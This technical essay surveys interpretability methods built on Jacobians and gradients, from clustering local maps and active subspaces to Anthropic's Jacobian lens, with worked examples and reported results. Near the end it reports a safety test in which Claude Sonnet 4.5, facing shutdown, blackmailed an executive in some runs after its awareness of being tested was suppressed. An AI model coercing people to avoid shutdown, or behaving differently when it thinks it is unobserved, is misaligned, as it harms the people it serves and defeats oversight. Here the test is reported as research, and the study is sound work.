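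This score averaged 41.0 in Heschl's gyrus and 59.7 in the higher area before the alignment, and 38.8 and 46.8 after it. More than half of the apparent difference between the areas therefore came from timing. Without the alignment, a clustering algorithm could have sorted the grids by when a sound occurred instead of by which sound the site responded to.

Keshishian and colleagues then clustered the aligned grids with k-means, using correlation as the similarity. They chose the number of clusters with the gap statistic, which checks whether the clusters are tighter than expected in data without groups. About 85% of sites had only one main cluster. At some of the others, the network applied clearly different patterns to different kinds of sound. The shape scores were far above 1 in both areas, so a single cluster does not mean a single receptive field. At most sites the shapes varied without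 forming separate groups, like the gradients around the circle.

The grids seem reliable. Keshishian and colleagues trained 20 networks per site, each on all but a different twentieth of the data. They then averaged the networks' receptive fields, setting a weight to zero unless at least 19 networks agreed on its sign. Every grid uses the same frequencies and time steps, so they did not need to match hidden units between networks. The measures of gain, timing and shape were also very similar when the networks started from different random weights.

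Removing a transformation can hide something important. Here, temporal hold was one of the main differences between the two areas, so it is best to measure the transformation before removing it. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* later used the same three measures for individual neurons. *Convolutional neural network models describe the encoding subspace of local circuits* also computes a Jacobian at every moment, but summarises the results as a subspace instead of sorting them into clusters.

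### Clustering parameter gradients

The best-known clustering of this kind in language models groups tokens by the gradient of the model's loss (its prediction error) with respect to its weights. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) use it in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* to look for quanta, the many separate skills that they propose make up a model's abilities. Unlike an input Jacobian, which describes how the output responds to the input with the weights fixed, this gradient has one entry per weight and also depends on which next token is correct.

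The two kinds of derivative contain different information. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation vector h by a weight matrix, and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the result. The gradient for that matrix is δhᵀ. For two examples, the inner product of these gradients is

(δ·δ′)(h·h′),

so they are similar only if both the layer's inputs and the error signals are similar. (In a transformer, the full gradient adds up such terms over the positions in the text.) Clustering these gradients therefore finds examples that would change the weights in similar ways, but it does not give input and output directions for a feature.

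Michaud and colleagues scale each gradient to length 1 and compute the cosine similarity c between every pair. They convert c to 1 − arccos(c)/π, which is 1 for identical directions, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. Opposite gradients should be in separate clusters here, because the sign shows whether raising a weight would increase or reduce the loss.

They then apply spectral clustering, which treats the examples as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar examples. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each example new coordinates, then runs k-means on those coordinates.

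The experiment used 10,000 tokens and the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. It included only tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly, since a wrong prediction may not reflect any skill. It left out tokens that the model could copy from earlier in the text, because these were hard to group in early experiments. The gradients covered the attention and MLP layers but not the embeddings.

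Many of the 400 clusters made sense. One contained numbers that continue a sequence, even though the correct tokens were all different. A second model, trained on simple children's stories, had clusters for "time" after "Once upon a", for a comma after a phrase such as "A few moments later", and for quotation marks that open a line of speech.

However, most clusters in the Pythia model involved predicting the same token. Michaud and colleagues inspected them and thought the examples in a cluster usually shared a reason for the answer as well as the answer itself. The method tends to group examples with the same correct token because their error signals start out similar at the output. An untrained copy of the model would have some of this similarity too, so clustering its gradients would be a useful comparison.

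Michaud and colleagues tried many numbers of clusters because it was unclear in advance which to use, and none stood out as the right one. Their theory predicts that cluster sizes fall off as a power of rank, with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24 by combining the curves for different numbers of clusters, and estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

They also tested the method on an artificial task with 500 known skills, exactly one of which applied to each example. Gradients for the same skill were more similar on average. But the cluster sizes gave an exponent of about −1.1 when the true value was −1.4, so the method can get group sizes wrong even when separate groups exist.

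### When features combine freely

The assumption that each example uses one skill rarely holds for real text, and Michaud and colleagues themselves call it "likely unrealistic". As models grow, the loss on most tokens falls at several different sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to the same prediction.

A serious problem for clustering local maps is that there can be far more maps than features. If the Jacobian is a sum of n feature terms bₖaₖᵀ, each of which can be on or off independently, there are 2ⁿ different maps. With 20 features, there are only 20 pairs of directions to find but 1,048,576 maps, so nearly every one of 10,000 inputs would have its own map.

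Using fewer clusters does not solve this. Suppose the n terms bₖaₖᵀ are perpendicular and equally strong, and each is on half the time. Splitting the inputs by whether feature 1 is on removes only 1/n of the variance in the maps, or 5% for 20 features, and no split into two groups removes more. Grouping the inputs by which of ten features are on removes half the variance when there are 20 features, but requires 1,024 clusters. Each cluster's average map still mixes the features that are on throughout the cluster with half-strength copies of the ten that vary.

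Individual features can still be recovered from the differences between clusters. If two clusters differ only in feature 1, with the other features equally common in both, subtracting one average map from the other leaves exactly b₁a₁ᵀ. But nothing makes k-means split by feature 1 rather than feature 2, so another run may well return different clusters.

The gates in a real network are not independent. The home-loan network has ten hidden units, which allow up to 1,024 gate patterns, but the training data produced only 62. Clustering is most promising when features exclude one another or when a few combinations of them cover nearly all inputs.

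This condition can fail even in simple arithmetic. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) trains a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. The examples can be grouped by the position of the answer digit or by whether that digit needs a carry. Clustering them by how their loss fell during training separated them by position but not by carry. The paper's method, which first splits the changes in loss along separate gradient directions, also separated them by carry.

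Clustering can still reveal differences between examples that a study would otherwise group together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates which parts of a model matter for each example and clusters the examples by these estimates. It finds that examples of the same task can rely on different mechanisms, which researchers may mistake for one if they pool the whole task. But it acknowledges that the result depends on the number of clusters, the distance measure, the clustering algorithm and the dimensionality reduction method.

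*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) raises a more basic objection to Michaud and colleagues' method, which is that clustering gradients does not decompose them. Dictionary learning writes each gradient as a sum of a few shared directions, so n directions can cover all 2ⁿ combinations. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) applied it to the parameter gradients of 5,000 documents used to fine-tune Gemma 3 4B, and learned 500 directions. Some corresponded to recognisable tasks, such as arithmetic or correcting grammar. Changing the model's weights along one of the directions raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%.

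The signs of these directions were again arbitrary, so Rosser tried both. The number of directions is still hard to choose, since correcting grammar appeared three times. For each direction, Rosser also measured the average cosine similarity between the gradients of the documents that used it most. Only 43 of the 500 directions scored above 0.1, and Rosser considers most of the rest noise or overly broad mixtures. But the bulleted-list direction scored just 0.103, so this score poorly predicts which directions affect the model's behaviour.

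## Averaging squared Jacobians before decomposing them

Alignment and clustering both have to reconcile local maps after comparing them one by one. Averaging over inputs first and decomposing only once avoids this. The matrix to average is JᵀJ, which keeps the input directions and strengths of a Jacobian's SVD:

JᵀJ = σ₁² v₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂² v₂v₂ᵀ + …

The sum doesn't depend on the signs or order of the singular vectors, or on the rotation of vectors with equal singular values. The average over N inputs,

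M = (1/N) Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x),

therefore needs no sign flips, matching or reference input. M is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors w₁, w₂, …, and sorting them by eigenvalue λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … gives one ordered basis for all inputs.

To see what these eigenvectors maximise, take a unit vector z in the input space. A small step along z moves the output at a rate of ‖J(x)z‖, and the average of its square is

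(1/N) Σₓ ‖J(x)z‖² = zᵀMz = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …,

where cᵢ = z·wᵢ. The cᵢ² add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and it is largest when z = w₁. The first eigenvector is therefore the direction to which the network is most sensitive on average, in the squared sense. Each later one maximises the same quantity among directions perpendicular to those before it.

M handles a case where the Fréchet basis fails. Suppose two perpendicular directions a and b have strengths 2 and 1 at 60% of inputs, and 1 and 2 at the other 40%. The eigenvalues of M are then 2.8 and 2.2, and its eigenvectors are a and b. With an even split, both eigenvalues would be 2.5 and every direction in the plane would be an eigenvector.

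Squaring the Jacobians also discards information. For f(x) = x², the slopes 2 and −2 both contribute 4. Averaging J itself would keep the signs, but the two slopes would cancel. M contains no output directions either. Averaging JJᵀ supplies them but does not pair them with the input directions.

Rare features contribute little to the average, because each feature's contribution is its squared strength times how often it is active. A feature active on one input in 1,000 must be about 32 times as strong as one that is always active to contribute as much.

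### Active subspaces

Engineers call the span of the leading eigenvectors of M an active subspace. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) developed the theory for functions with one output and took the name from a 2010 doctoral thesis by Russi. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) traces the matrix to earlier statistical work on average derivatives.

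The usual purpose is to replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation that depends on only a few combinations of the simulation's inputs. For example, the gradient of exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) always points along (0.7, 0.3), so M has one nonzero eigenvalue and one gradient is enough to find that direction. Constantine and colleagues tested the method on a simulation with 100 random parameters. Engineers still use it, as in *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026).

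Near-equal eigenvalues are still a problem, but only in one matrix. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) shows that random sampling estimates the span of the first n eigenvectors accurately if there is a large gap after the n-th eigenvalue, and recommends choosing n at the largest gap. Computing M separately on two halves of the data would show which eigenvectors are stable. Constantine and colleagues warn that sampling can miss important directions if the function varies only in a small part of its input space.

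M also ignores how much the inputs vary. A network may be very sensitive to a direction along which real inputs hardly differ. *Gradient-based dimension reduction of multivariate vector-valued functions* (2018) corrects for this, for functions with several outputs, by solving

Mv = λΣ⁻¹v,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. This is equivalent to whitening the inputs, so that they have variance 1 in every direction, and then finding the eigenvectors of M in the new coordinates.

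### The Local Interaction Basis

Whitening is also part of the most direct attempt to use M for interpretability. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, wanted a basis for every layer of a network in which each feature affects only a few features in the next layer. Their method (LIB) works backwards from the output:

1. In each layer, centre the activations, run PCA, and drop directions with almost no variance.
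2. In the last layer, stop there and use the principal components as the features. In every other layer, divide each component by its standard deviation, which whitens the activations.
3. Moving back one layer at a time, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to this layer's whitened activations at every input, and average JᵀJ.
4. Rotate the activations into the eigenvectors of this average, and drop those with near-zero eigenvalues, since they have almost no effect on the next layer.
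5. Multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue, so that its scale reflects its effect on the next layer.

Whitening makes each derivative measure the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. Whitened activations also stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so step 4 can use the Jacobians to choose the rotation without undoing step 2.

At a single input, the SVD gives the sparsest possible interactions, since each right singular vector affects exactly one left singular vector. This is generally not true after averaging. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their averaged basis as a guess at the best one for a whole dataset and have not proved that it gives the sparsest interactions.

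In a transformer, the Jacobian has a block for every pair of token positions, so step 3 takes a lot of computation. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce it with random signs. If a₁, a₂, … are the derivatives of a feature at different output positions, and each φₛ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average of (Σₛ φₛaₛ)² is exactly Σₛ aₛ², because the cross terms cancel. One gradient of the randomly signed sum therefore replaces a separate gradient for each position. They used only one set of signs per text, because computing time is better used on more texts than on more signs.

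### Toy networks and language models

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with ordinary PCA of the activations, which does not use Jacobians. For each basis, they estimated how strongly each feature affects each feature in the next layer, then removed the weakest connections until performance dropped. When the interactions are sparser, more connections can be removed before this happens.

Bushnaq and colleagues first compared LIB with PCA on a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. Such networks are known to represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a good feature should mostly contain one frequency. They trained five networks from different random seeds and counted the leading features that were more than 90% one frequency. LIB and PCA tied in three networks, PCA led by 16 to 14 in one, and LIB led by 13 to 5 in the other.

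LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions the network does not use. Among the first 25 features of the middle layer in each network, a total of 14 PCA features seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with three LIB features. LIB also needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the following layer in only three.

The results were clearer for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of all five networks. It also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several. In the last layer, this direction alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network.

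Bushnaq and colleagues then set this feature to its average value for the image's true group, which raised accuracy on the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the intervention gives the network part of the answer, but it does show that the network uses the direction as they had interpreted it. These are weak classifiers, however, given that logistic regression on the pixels reaches 41%.

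On language models, LIB gained little over PCA. In GPT-2 small, 80 to 95% of the connections in either basis could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1, and LIB's small advantage was noisy. The first four LIB directions tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA gave very similar results. Most of the other LIB directions inspected had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the first token of surnames and brand names, but also responded to other text.

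LIB's main assumption is that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect this is wrong, because language models may have many more. That would explain why the method worked better on toy networks, but the experiments don't isolate this cause. Computing the GPT-2 Jacobians took about 24 GPU-hours for only 500 texts. On the much smaller TinyStories-1M, they used more data, and LIB consistently needed fewer connections than PCA in the attention and MLP layers. They did not repeat the GPT-2 experiment with more data because a similar improvement would still have been too small for their purposes.

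### Comparing M with trained weights

Other researchers have found that M resembles the weights a network learns. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022; revised version in *Science*, 2024), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues call M the average gradient outer product (AGOP), because JᵀJ for a single output is the gradient times its transpose. For a layer that multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, they propose that training makes WᵀW proportional to M, computed with respect to h. Later papers allow a power, WᵀW ∝ M^α. The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the right singular vectors of W, which SeFa uses to edit StyleGAN images. If the proposal holds, M has the same eigenvectors as WᵀW, which doesn't depend on the input.

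Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks to recognise attributes in face photographs. For four attributes, the correlation between M and WᵀW in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998. On 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85 in networks with five hidden layers. For these tasks, they subtracted the initial weights from W before comparing, so the correlation is based on how training changed the weights.

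Unexpectedly, in a network trained to detect lipstick, the largest diagonal entries of M were for pixels around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips reduced accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance.

Some of the correlation follows from the chain rule. The derivative with respect to h is the derivative with respect to Wh, multiplied by W. Hence

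M = WᵀKW,

where K is the average of the same squared Jacobian, taken with respect to Wh. If K were a multiple of the identity, M would be proportional to WᵀW in any network, trained or not. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, attribute the correlation that develops during training to gradient descent, which aligns the left singular vectors of W with the derivatives behind K. If K becomes proportional to WWᵀ, for example, M becomes proportional to (WᵀW)².

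Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that M = (WᵀW)ᴸ throughout training for the first layer of a linear network with L layers, if neighbouring layers start out balanced in scale. In one of their experiments, on a network with five linear layers, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and M^(1/5) rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000, so a high score needs to be compared with its value before training.

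*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) derives a different formula for WᵀW, which combines the layer's activations with the gradients of the loss and holds exactly once training with weight decay has converged. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this formula generally matched the weights better than M did. The paper also constructs cases in which M is nearly uncorrelated with the weights. M is therefore often a good approximation to what a layer has learned, but not a reliable one.

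### Reading and steering language models

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) find a concept in a language model using prompts that people have labelled as containing the concept or not. For each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor of the label from that layer's activations. They compute M for this predictor, use M to reweight the activations, and train the predictor again. After several rounds, they take the top eigenvector of M as the concept's direction in that layer. Projecting activations onto it detects the concept, and adding a multiple of it to the activations steers the model's text towards the concept.

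With directions from all layers of Llama 3.1 8B combined, their method detected hallucinations in the HaluEval benchmark with 93.8% accuracy. Replacing their predictor with logistic regression gave 93.5%, so M contributed little there. With a single layer, their method scored slightly below linear and logistic regression on HaluEval. It scored above both on three other benchmarks, but on two of these the differences were within the reported uncertainty. The steering examples cover many more concepts, including programming languages and Shakespearean English. *Science* published the work in February 2026, according to MIT News.

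An eigenvector v of M still has an arbitrary sign, which matters for steering because −v would push the model away from the concept. But the sign now has to be chosen only once for all inputs. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) and *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) both choose the sign that makes projections onto v correlate positively with the labels.

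These successes are only indirect evidence about per-input Jacobians, because the gradients are those of the added predictor, not the language model, and the labels specify the concept in advance. The results show that the leading eigenvector can isolate one chosen concept, but not that the eigenvectors of M for the language model itself would separate all its features.

### Perpendicular eigenvectors and overlapping features

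In the earlier two-feature layer, with input directions a₁ and a₂ at 0 and 60 degrees and perpendicular output directions, they do not separate even two. Averaging over one input with gates (2, 1) and another with gates (1, 2) gives

M = 2.5 a₁a₁ᵀ + 2.5 a₂a₂ᵀ.

M has eigenvalues 3.75 and 1.25, with eigenvectors at 30 and 120 degrees. The gap between the eigenvalues is wide, so the eigenvectors would barely change with a new sample of similar inputs, but neither matches a feature. Adding more inputs cannot fix this, because the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues are always perpendicular and these features are not. No other decomposition of M can identify the features either, because a network whose features do lie at 30 and 120 degrees, with average squared strengths of 3.75 and 1.25, has the same M.

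Features can also mix when their input directions are perpendicular. Tansley and colleagues give the example f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. The two hidden units have weights along the axes, but both contribute to the same output. Both are active on a quarter of the inputs, where the gradient is (1, 1). Over all inputs, M has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5). Its eigenvectors lie at 45 and 135 degrees, so each one combines the two units' input directions.

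Here WᵀW is the identity matrix, which is not proportional to any positive power of M, so the proposed relation between them fails. Radhakrishnan and colleagues use the Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices as their measure. That correlation is exactly 1 in this example, because M is 0.25 times the identity plus 0.25 in every entry. A high correlation with WᵀW therefore does not show that the eigenvectors of M are the network's features.

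Whitening can solve the first of these problems in some cases. It turns a₁ and a₂ into Σ^½a₁ and Σ^½a₂, which are perpendicular if a₁·x and a₂·x are uncorrelated across the data. If the two features also differ in average strength after whitening, the eigenvectors recover both, even though the original directions are 60 degrees apart. So LIB needs features to be roughly uncorrelated, but they don't have to be perpendicular in the original activations.

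No such change of coordinates lets the method find more features than there are dimensions. For example, three equally strong features at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a plane, with mutually perpendicular output directions, give an M proportional to the identity. Every direction in the plane is then an eigenvector, so the features' directions can't be recovered from M. GPT-2 small's main activation vectors have 768 entries, so M can give at most 768 directions per layer, while the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on one layer of GPT-2 had 16,384.

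## Averaging Jacobians over prompts: the Jacobian lens

The average of JᵀJ has no output side and yields no more directions than the layer has dimensions. Averaging the Jacobians themselves keeps the output side, which already has labels in a language model because the model scores each token in its vocabulary along a fixed direction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) use these labels to define one direction per token in every layer of Anthropic's Claude models, and call the method the Jacobian lens.

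### One mean Jacobian per layer

A transformer keeps a vector for each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at position t after layer ℓ. A small change to it can alter the final vectors at position t and at all later positions, but not at earlier ones, because attention only looks backwards. The lens uses the average of these effects,

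J̄ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

taken over source positions t, over positions t′ ≥ t, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text like the model's pretraining data. This gives one square matrix per layer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in most of the experiments, the derivatives stop at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.

To compute row i for one prompt, Gurnee and colleagues sum entry i of the final vectors over all positions and differentiate the sum with respect to every h_ℓ,t. One backward pass gives these derivatives for all layers and positions, so each prompt needs one pass per residual stream entry. Unlike the Local Interaction Basis, the lens needs no random signs, because a plain mean has no cross terms.

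An activation h at layer ℓ then gives a ranked list of tokens:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J̄h)).

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token and is used by the model to score next tokens. The norm step is the model's final normalisation, and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers give "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

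An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to h, which amounts to replacing J̄ with the identity matrix. This works fairly well in late layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so most of h reaches the end unchanged. It works less well in earlier layers because the layers after them still add a lot.

### Tokens in place of singular vectors

Let w be the row of W_U for one token. Ignoring the normalisation, the token's score is w·(J̄h), which equals (J̄ᵀw)·h. The vector J̄ᵀw is the token's lens vector, the corresponding row of W_U J̄.

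A singular value decomposition of the Jacobian on a single prompt shows why these vectors need no alignment. If J = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, then

Jᵀw = Σᵢ σᵢ (uᵢ·w) vᵢ.

As with JᵀJ, the arbitrary signs, order and rotations of the singular vectors make no difference. Each prompt therefore gives one vector for "spider", with a definite sign and length, which can be averaged directly with the "spider" vectors from other prompts. The token also identifies the vector in every layer, so vectors don't need to be matched across layers either.

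Lens vectors don't have to be perpendicular. In the earlier two-feature example (inputs at 0 and 60 degrees, perpendicular outputs), the mean Jacobian is ḡ₁b₁a₁ᵀ + ḡ₂b₂a₂ᵀ, where ḡ₁ and ḡ₂ are the average gates. A token whose row of W_U is b₁ has lens vector ḡ₁a₁, which points exactly along the first feature. Neither the singular vectors of J nor the eigenvectors of the average JᵀJ could recover that direction.

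The result depends on having the right tokens, though. If a token's row lies halfway between b₁ and b₂ and the average gates are equal, its lens vector is at 30 degrees, the same mixture that the SVD returned. In general, a lens vector is the sum of the input directions of all the features that affect its token, each weighted by how strongly and how often that feature affects it.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so one activation can be written as a combination of lens vectors in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues look for a combination of only a few vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative coefficients. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. It is a union of cones, one for each choice of vectors, rather than a subspace. An SVD does not determine the sign of a singular vector, but the sign of a lens vector matters because the negative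 of the "spider" vector does not count as an amount of "spider".

A drawback of such easy naming is that every token receives a vector in every layer, even if the model has no corresponding feature. The name describes the vector's average effect on the output, and only experiments can show whether the model uses the direction for anything else.

### What cancels in the mean

Suppose the Jacobian contains +wvᵀ on half of the inputs and −wvᵀ on the rest. These terms average to zero, so the lens misses v, even though the model responds to v equally strongly on every input. The average of JᵀJ would keep v. With a 60/40 split, the mean Jacobian keeps a fifth of the term's strength. A direction that marks a claim as false could behave like this if it raised the score of "yes" after one kind of question and lowered it after another.

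For any direction v, the two averages are related by

mean ‖Jv‖² = ‖J̄v‖² + mean ‖(J − J̄)v‖².

The average of JᵀJ measures the left side. The mean Jacobian keeps the first term on the right but drops the second, which is the part that varies with the context. Computing both averages would therefore show which directions the lens misses.

Some of this loss is intentional. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to talk about a concept with how it uses the concept in that prompt, and they want only the general tendency. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) call the averaging the "conceptual heart of the method". But averaging also cancels consistent rules that depend on context, such as "raise this token in questions and lower it in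 statements", as thoroughly as it cancels noise.

Averaging also shrinks the effects of rare features. A feature active at one position in 1,000 must be 1,000 times as strong as one that is always active to contribute equally to the mean Jacobian, but only about 32 times as strong for the average of JᵀJ. Few of the 1,000 prompts can have much to do with spiders, so it is surprising that the "spider" vector works at all.

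Nanda (2026) offers a hypothesis that could explain this in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited him to write. Many parts of a model may have to write or read the same concept, and this is easiest if they all use the same direction for it, though which direction hardly matters. If training repeatedly pushes them slightly towards the direction that makes the model say the word, those pushes add up while others cancel. The derivative for "spider" would then point in roughly the right direction even on a prompt about something else.

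### Varying the prompts and the derivative

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate concept that the model should compute but not output. They measured how often that concept appeared among the top k tokens in any layer, for a range of values of k. The lens beat the logit lens even when its Jacobians were averaged over only 10 prompts, and adding more prompts improved it modestly. Nanda calls the results with a single prompt "pretty respectable".

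That doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that averaging over contexts is essential, because even one prompt gives an average over many contexts, though all from the same text. A 128-token prompt contains 8,256 pairs of a source position and a position at or after it. These scores don't show whether two separate sets of prompts would give the same vector for each token.

The choice of derivative made little difference overall. Gurnee and colleagues tried replacing the mean with a median, holding the attention patterns fixed while differentiating, and using only the current position or only later positions. Fixing the attention patterns sometimes gave vectors with larger causal effects. Nanda points out that the versions limited to the current position scored only slightly above the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage comes from including later positions. In his example, the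 model retrieves "basketball" as soon as it processes the name "Michael Jordan", although it may not need the word until much later.

The Jacobian lens scored higher than the logit lens on all six sets. The margin was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for the other four sets, which included multilingual prompts and rhyme planning. Deleting the Jacobian lens vectors also changed the model's output on the two-step questions about twice as much as deleting the logit lens vectors did.

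The tuned lens, which learns a linear map from each layer to the model's final prediction, did worse than both. On a question that required identifying Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Nanda's explanation is that a fitted map uses anything that tends to accompany a concept, including conclusions the model has not yet computed, whereas a derivative measures only the effect of slightly increasing the concept.

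However, Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens captures much of the same structure as the Jacobian lens. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel takes this as a reason not to name the space after the Jacobian, in criticisms summarised in the newsletter article *Anthropic’s global workvibes theory*. The two lenses give different vectors in the middle layers, where the cosine similarity between their vectors for the same token rises from near zero to about 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. The Jacobian lens finds better directions in those layers, but it isn't the only way to detect intermediate concepts.

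### Swapping one token for another

If lens vectors are global features, exchanging two of them should have a predictable effect on any prompt. Gurnee and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Put the lens vectors of the two tokens, for example "spider" and "ant", into the columns of a matrix V.
2. Compute c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The two entries of c say how much of each vector the activation contains.
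3. Exchange the two entries to get c′, and replace h with h + V(c′ − c).

The pseudoinverse corrects for overlap between the vectors. If two unit-length lens vectors are 60 degrees apart and the activation equals the first, the activation's inner products with them are 1 and 0.5, but c is (1, 0). The part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

After this swap, Sonnet 4.5 answered the question about the web-spinning animal with "6" instead of "8". On 50 such two-step questions, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave the answer that matched the replacement in 70% of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

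The "spider" vector might contain some of the "8" vector, in which case the swap would change the answer without any reasoning about ants. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests the model computes the answer from that concept.

A second experiment bears more directly on whether a direction keeps its meaning across inputs. It applies the same swap to prompts that ask different things about the same word. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across 192 trials with 16 question templates, the swap succeeded 76 times at normal strength and 101 times at double strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none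 of the 48 with number words.

Failures were most common when the original word's lens vector was only weakly present before the swap. The model may represent small numbers in directions that don't match their tokens, or it may process them in some other way. Lens vectors can therefore work for one kind of concept and not another, so a good result for "France" is only weak evidence that the method will work for "seven".

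These vectors were chosen for their effect on the output, so they might steer the model well even if the model doesn't use them to represent the concept. Gurnee and colleagues therefore computed concept vectors without the lens, using average activations on prompts about each concept. They split each vector into a combination of 16 or 25 lens vectors and a remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part.

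| What they swapped | "Think of a sport" and similar: new item among the top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vectors' variance in the first task and roughly 10 to 15% in the second. The remainder's effect on the answer fell from 28% to 6% when Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, so most of that effect came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

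The remainder may still matter in other ways. In a follow-up on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Viswanath split concept vectors into the same two parts and injected each. When the injected part lay outside the J-space, the model answered that it noticed nothing, but Viswanath reports that this part still had causal effects.

Interventions on longer outputs are harder to interpret. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues deleted the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it did so in 13. The share of runs in which it said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Nanda thinks the effect is probably real, but warns that deleting these vectors also makes the model less likely to write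 the words, and that not having written "this is a test" may itself change how the model goes on to behave.

He also expects errors in the lens vectors to harm interventions more than reading. Even with an exact lens vector, moving the activation along a₁ in the two-feature example also activates the second feature at half strength, because the input directions overlap.

### How much of the model the lens covers

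At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors improve the reconstruction of an activation by more than random directions would. Together they explain at most 10% more of its variance than the same number of random directions. This baseline is needed because the best 25 vectors from any large set would explain some of the variance. Similarly, at most about 15% of sparse autoencoder features align with a few lens vectors, excluding features that merely trigger the next token. Many of the rest track syntax or bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

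To find out what this small part does, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a band of layers, but kept the vectors for any token the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy fell to almost zero on two-step questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification. They compare the J-space to the global workspace that one neuroscientific theory associates with conscious access, but they take no position on whether the models experience anything.

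A concept can also appear in the lens without the model using that representation for its task. When a model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model name French as the language and give Victor Hugo when asked for an author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens, so an empty readout doesn't show that the model lacks the information. For example, when a model breaks lines at a fixed width, it keeps track of the number of characters, but no number appears in the lens unless the prompt asks for one.

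In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. The lens vectors there lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and their readouts almost never match the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether these layers contain nothing the model could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there. Cancellation in the average could also produce this pattern. An early activation passes through more layers before the output, so its effect has more chances to depend on the context, and only a few directions may keep a consistent effect.

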